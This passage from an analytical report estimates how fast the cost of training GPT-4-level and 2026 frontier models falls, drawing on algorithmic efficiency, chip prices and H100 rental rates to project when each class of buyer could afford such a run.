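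The least certain input is k, which is estimated from twelve models. The first Llama generation implies a saving of 5x a year, Llama 2 implies 4x and Llama 3.1 implies 20x. A low k means that extra compute adds little ability, so better methods must explain more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1x to 50x a year. Tracking the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable models, gives 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x.

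The paper leaves out models trained by distillation, so the sixfold rate is suitable for a forecast of training from scratch. But it assumes the same rate at every scale, and it says the rate may be higher at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹ FLOP, which is roughly what an individual could pay for. Some of the gain also comes from reasoning models, which do more computation when they answer. All the models that advanced the frontier in the year after September 2024 were reasoning models.

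Evidence from Anthropic also points to fast progress. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, under five times the estimate for GPT-4. Under Scharre's trend, the largest training run of 2026 would take about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

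The *Rosetta Stone* figures don't support a word as strong as "dominated". Frontier ability rose 0.55 units a year in that study, and better methods accounted for 0.30 of that, just over half. A company that kept up with the frontier without any growth in compute would have needed the full 0.55 from better methods, which is a saving of about 26x a year. Anthropic's compute presumably grew somewhat, so its rate is probably below 26x, but it could well be above 6x.

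An outsider can't count on the same rate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks the company trains more efficiently than most of its competitors, according to the IT之家 news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

### What chips cost to buy and to rent

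Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The estimate uses purchase prices for the chips, excluding the rest of the server, and its data stop at the end of 2025.

Most universities and individuals would rent, and rental prices moved differently. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, includes a price history for the H100. The table gives the middle half of its surveyed prices for a one-year contract.

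| Period | Rent per H100-hour, one-year contract |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

The $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed was therefore the going rate when it released DeepSeek-V3. Rents fell through most of 2025, then rose almost 40% between October and March. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand from AI agents, coding tools and image and video generation, and to a jump in memory prices that made new servers more expensive. Many in the industry had expected rents to fall, because the newer Blackwell chips do the same work for less money.

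H100 rents were still high in the autumn. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The rise may now be reversing, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in late November.

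SemiAnalysis also publishes a broader index that combines market prices with its contract survey and gives more weight to the largest cloud companies. On this index, the price of an H100 fell instead, from $3.91 in late 2024 to $2.80 in March 2026. A B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, rented for $3.68 on the same index in April, about 1.3 times as much as an H100. Nvidia rates it at about 2.3 times the speed, so a dollar spent on a B200 bought roughly 1.7 times as many operations.

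A one-time rise in rents delays every date, but not by much. Going from $2 to $2.74 an hour multiplies the price of a run by 1.37, which delays a buyer by about four months if training costs fall 2.5x a year and by less than three months if they fall 4x. At the advertised $3.53, the delays are about seven months and five months, respectively.

A lasting stall in rents would do more damage. If better methods cut costs 2.7x a year, total costs for someone who kept renting H100s fell only about 2.3x a year between the end of 2024 and October 2026, because rents rose. This estimate is rough because it mixes two rent indexes. Still, renters can't assume the 49% annual gain that buyers of new chips got.

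Finding the chips may also be harder than paying for them. In early 2026, half the providers SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left. A university would be looking for about that many, since $350,000 would rent 64 chips for about 12 weeks at $2.74 per chip per hour.

The price of using AI models can't replace these figures. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rental prices and AI token prices moved in opposite directions in 2026.

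### The years for each actor class

The inputs support three annual rates of cost decline. The slow rate is 2.5x, the rate at which GPT-2 became cheaper. The middle rate is 4x, the older algorithmic estimate of 2.7x multiplied by a chip improvement of 1.49x a year. The fast rate is about 8x, the new algorithmic estimate of 6x multiplied by 1.36x, the bottom of Epoch AI's hardware interval. Using 1.49x would give 9x, but the lower hardware figure suits a buyer who has to rent.

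If training costs fall by a factor of r each year, a price of C falls to a budget of B in ln(C / B) / ln(r) years. DeepSeek-V3's training cost was $5.6 million at the end of 2024. If that cost falls 4x a year, a buyer with $10,000 will have to wait ln(560) / ln(4), or about 4.6 years, until the middle of 2029.

| Actor class | Budget | 2.5x a year | 4x a year | 8x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | $100 million | 2023 | 2023 | 2023 |
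| Mid-size firm, largest | $100 million | 2023 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Mid-size firm, smallest; university, richest | $1 million | late 2026 | early 2026 | late 2025 |
| University, poorest | $100,000 | mid-2029 | late 2027 | end of 2026 |
| Individual, richest | $10,000 | late 2031 | mid-2029 | early 2028 |
| Individual, poorest | $1,000 | mid-2034 | early 2031 | early 2029 |

At all three rates, a university with $1 million can already pay for the final run. The run's implied price at the end of 2026 is about $900,000 if costs fall 2.5x a year, $350,000 at 4x and $88,000 at 8x. Scharre's figure of $250,000 lies between the last two, and costs would have to fall 4.7x a year from DeepSeek-V3's price to reach it.

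The dates depend on the cost of DeepSeek-V3, which is probably a little high as a starting point because the model was better than GPT-4. No cheaper training run both has a published cost and clearly matches GPT-4. Microsoft's Phi-4 comes closest, at an estimated $1.6 million in the same month. Starting from Phi-4 makes every date earlier, by 1.4 years at 2.5x, 11 months at 4x and seven months at 8x. An individual with $10,000 could then train a GPT-4-level model in 2030, 2028 or 2027, respectively. But these earlier dates apply only to those who can train on text from other models, as Microsoft did.

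Starting the projection from the $450,000 run for gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 would make the dates earlier still. Training would cost $10,000 by late 2029 if the price fell 2.5x a year, and by spring 2028 at 4x. If gpt-oss-20b matches GPT-4, the price was already below the $1.6 million that even the 8x column gives for that month. Because the model's test results conflict, the run is a poor basis for the main table.

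Ai2's Olmo 3, by contrast, is weak evidence against the faster rates. Its final run cost $2.75 million in November 2025, while the 4x trend gives $1.6 million for that date and the 8x trend less than $1 million. The evidence is weak because Ai2 was not trying to match GPT-4 at the lowest price and probably surpassed it.

The 4x column has the best support of the three for universities and firms. It agrees with the decline from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3, which was 3.0x to 4.4x a year depending on the starting cost. The 8x rate also fits if Phi-4 counts as a match for GPT-4, because at that rate GPT-4's cloud price of $78 million would have fallen to $2 million by the end of 2024. The slower column deserves more weight for individuals than for universities, since small runs may gain less from new methods.

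These projections assume that costs keep falling at a constant rate. If costs fall 4x a year until the end of 2026 and 8x a year afterwards, as might happen if AI systems speed up research, the $1,000 date moves from early 2031 to late 2029. The faster decline would shorten the wait most for the poorest buyers, because more of their wait falls after 2026.

### Which input moves the dates most

In the next table, one input changes at a time for an individual with $10,000. The starting point is the 4x column, which gives a date in mid-2029.

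| Input | Range | Resulting dates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost factor | 8x to 2.5x | early 2028 to late 2031 | 3.9 years |
| Costs outside the final run | none to ten times the run | mid-2029 to early 2031 | 1.7 years |
| Starting run | Phi-4 to DeepSeek-V3 | late 2028 to mid-2029 | 0.9 years |
| Growth in chip performance per dollar | 66% to 36% a year | early to late 2029 | 0.6 years |
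| Rent per chip-hour | $2.00 to $3.53 | mid-2029 to end of 2029 | 0.4 years |

The projection depends most on how fast the cost falls each year, and nearly all the uncertainty about that rate concerns methods. If chips improve 1.49x a year, methods must cut the cost by 1.7x a year for a total of 2.5x, or by 5.4x for a total of 8x. Both are well inside the range of 1x to 50x a year that Ho and colleagues give. That full range would put the $1,000 date anywhere between the start of 2027 and 2046. The 50x rate is hard to believe, because it would mean that a GPT-4-level run costs about $1,000 today.

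The rate matters more for smaller budgets. Going from 2.5x to 8x changes the date by about one year for a $1 million budget, two and a half years for $100,000 and more than five years for $1,000. For a well-funded university, the three rates give nearly the same date, and the quality of the starting run matters about as much as the rate.

Hardware has a small effect in the table because Epoch AI's interval is narrow. If performance per rented dollar stopped improving, the 4x rate would drop to 2.7x and the $10,000 date would be delayed by about 1.8 years, to 2031. That is more than four times the delay caused by the one-off rise to the advertised rent.

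### Adding the costs that a final run leaves out

The simplest way to include experiments, failed runs, wages and data is to multiply the price of the final run by m, the ratio of the whole project's cost to that price. This adds ln(m) / ln(r) years to the wait, whatever the budget.

| Project cost compared with final run | 2.5x a year | 4x a year | 8x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
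| 3 times | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 5 times | 1.8 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

For computing alone, the rows for two to five times match Cottier's 2022 interval, and the tenfold row fits a team still learning. The hardware figures for GPT-4 give a multiple of 2.3. A team that copies a published recipe, such as Olmo 3's, could probably stay near the bottom of this range.

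Leading companies may soon provide better numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track three things, including how compute is allocated. But a company searching for new methods runs many experiments that a team reproducing an old model doesn't need, so its ratio would overstate the cost of catching up.

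Wages don't fit a multiplier well, because they don't fall when chips get cheaper. If a university has $1 million for everything and hires a team like the one in Cottier's example, ten engineers who cost $750,000 for six months, it has $250,000 left for computing. If experiments and failures bring the cost of computing to three times that of the final run, the final run can cost only $83,000. The university would have to wait until 2029 at 2.5x a year, early 2028 at 4x or early 2027 at 8x, which is one to three years longer than the main table suggests.

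With $500,000, the same university could never hire that team, however cheap computing became. An actor with a lower budget therefore needs a smaller team, more automation or people paid by someone else. Universities often have doctoral students who are paid this way. Individuals usually count their own time as free, so a low multiplier is more plausible for them than for a firm, if they have the skill.

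The cost of data depends on what the buyer wants the model to do. Ai2's training text for Olmo 3 is free to download, and similar text is probably enough for a buyer who only wants to match GPT-4 on general benchmarks. A buyer who wants specialist knowledge may have to commission data from experts, which can cost a great deal. No reliable figure exists for that cost at GPT-4's level, so the tenfold row is a cautious allowance rather than a measurement.

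### The same calculation for a frontier model of 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models whose popularity drove up GPU rents in early 2026, can serve as an example. Anthropic has not published its training cost, but the ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP gives a rough limit. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the ceiling includes reinforcement learning. It applies to most, but not all, of the year's Claude models. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are under it, while the larger Mythos and Fable models may exceed it.

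At DeepSeek-V3's cost of $1.7 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, a run at the ceiling costs $170 million, about a ninth of the $1.5 billion that Scharre projected for the leading model of 2026. The table counts from early 2026 and uses the same three rates.

| Budget | 2.5x a year | 4x a year | 8x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| $1 million | 2031 | 2029 | 2028 |
| $100,000 | 2034 | 2031 | 2029 |
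| $10,000 | 2036 | 2033 | 2030 |
| $1,000 | 2039 | 2034 | 2031 |

A university with $1 million would wait between two and a half and six years. If the model took only 10²⁵ FLOP, all the dates would be 2.5 years earlier at the slow rate and 1.1 years earlier at the fast one, as in the tenfold row above. Anthropic says that many of its models used considerably less than the ceiling, so in this respect the dates are more likely too late than too early.

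This also affects regulation by training compute. Scharre warned that better methods would allow capable models to be trained with less compute than a fixed threshold, and by 2026 some frontier models were below 10²⁶ FLOP at release. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June. A run of that size costs about $17 million at DeepSeek-V3's rate, which a mid-size firm could afford. Even the lower threshold would not cover a new GPT-4-level model, which already took only about 10²⁴ FLOP to train at the end of 2024.

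The dates for Opus 4.6 are less reliable than those for GPT-4, and the unknown training cost is only part of the reason. GPT-4 got most of its ability from predicting text. A scaling law describes that stage well, and the stage's cost depends mostly on the number of operations. Kaplan points out that loss after this first stage doesn't measure what models learn in the reinforcement learning that follows, including how to write code and solve science problems. A buyer could match a 2026 model's loss and still have a much weaker model.

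The cost per operation of reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate. The model has to generate many attempts at each task, which typically uses a chip's capacity less fully than ordinary training does. The tasks also cost money to design and check, and a second developer can't get them from a published recipe. Two runs with the same total FLOP can therefore differ greatly in price and in the models they produce.

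Computation at the time of use causes a separate problem, because a reasoning model often scores higher when it works longer on each question. A buyer can reach a given score with an expensive training run and short answers, or with a cheaper run and long ones, so there is no single training price for that score. Suppose a university trains a model for $350,000 and spends $2 on computing to answer each hard question. After 175,000 such questions, it has spent as much on answers as on training.

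*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that much of the recent progress on demanding benchmarks has depended on models that cost more to run. It also finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5x to 10x a year, so the cost of long answers should not remain an obstacle for many years. A full forecast for a model like Opus 4.6 would need a training budget, a number of questions and a price per answer. The table above includes only the training budget, so its dates are the earliest at which a buyer could own such a model. The buyer might not yet be able to afford to use it at full strength.
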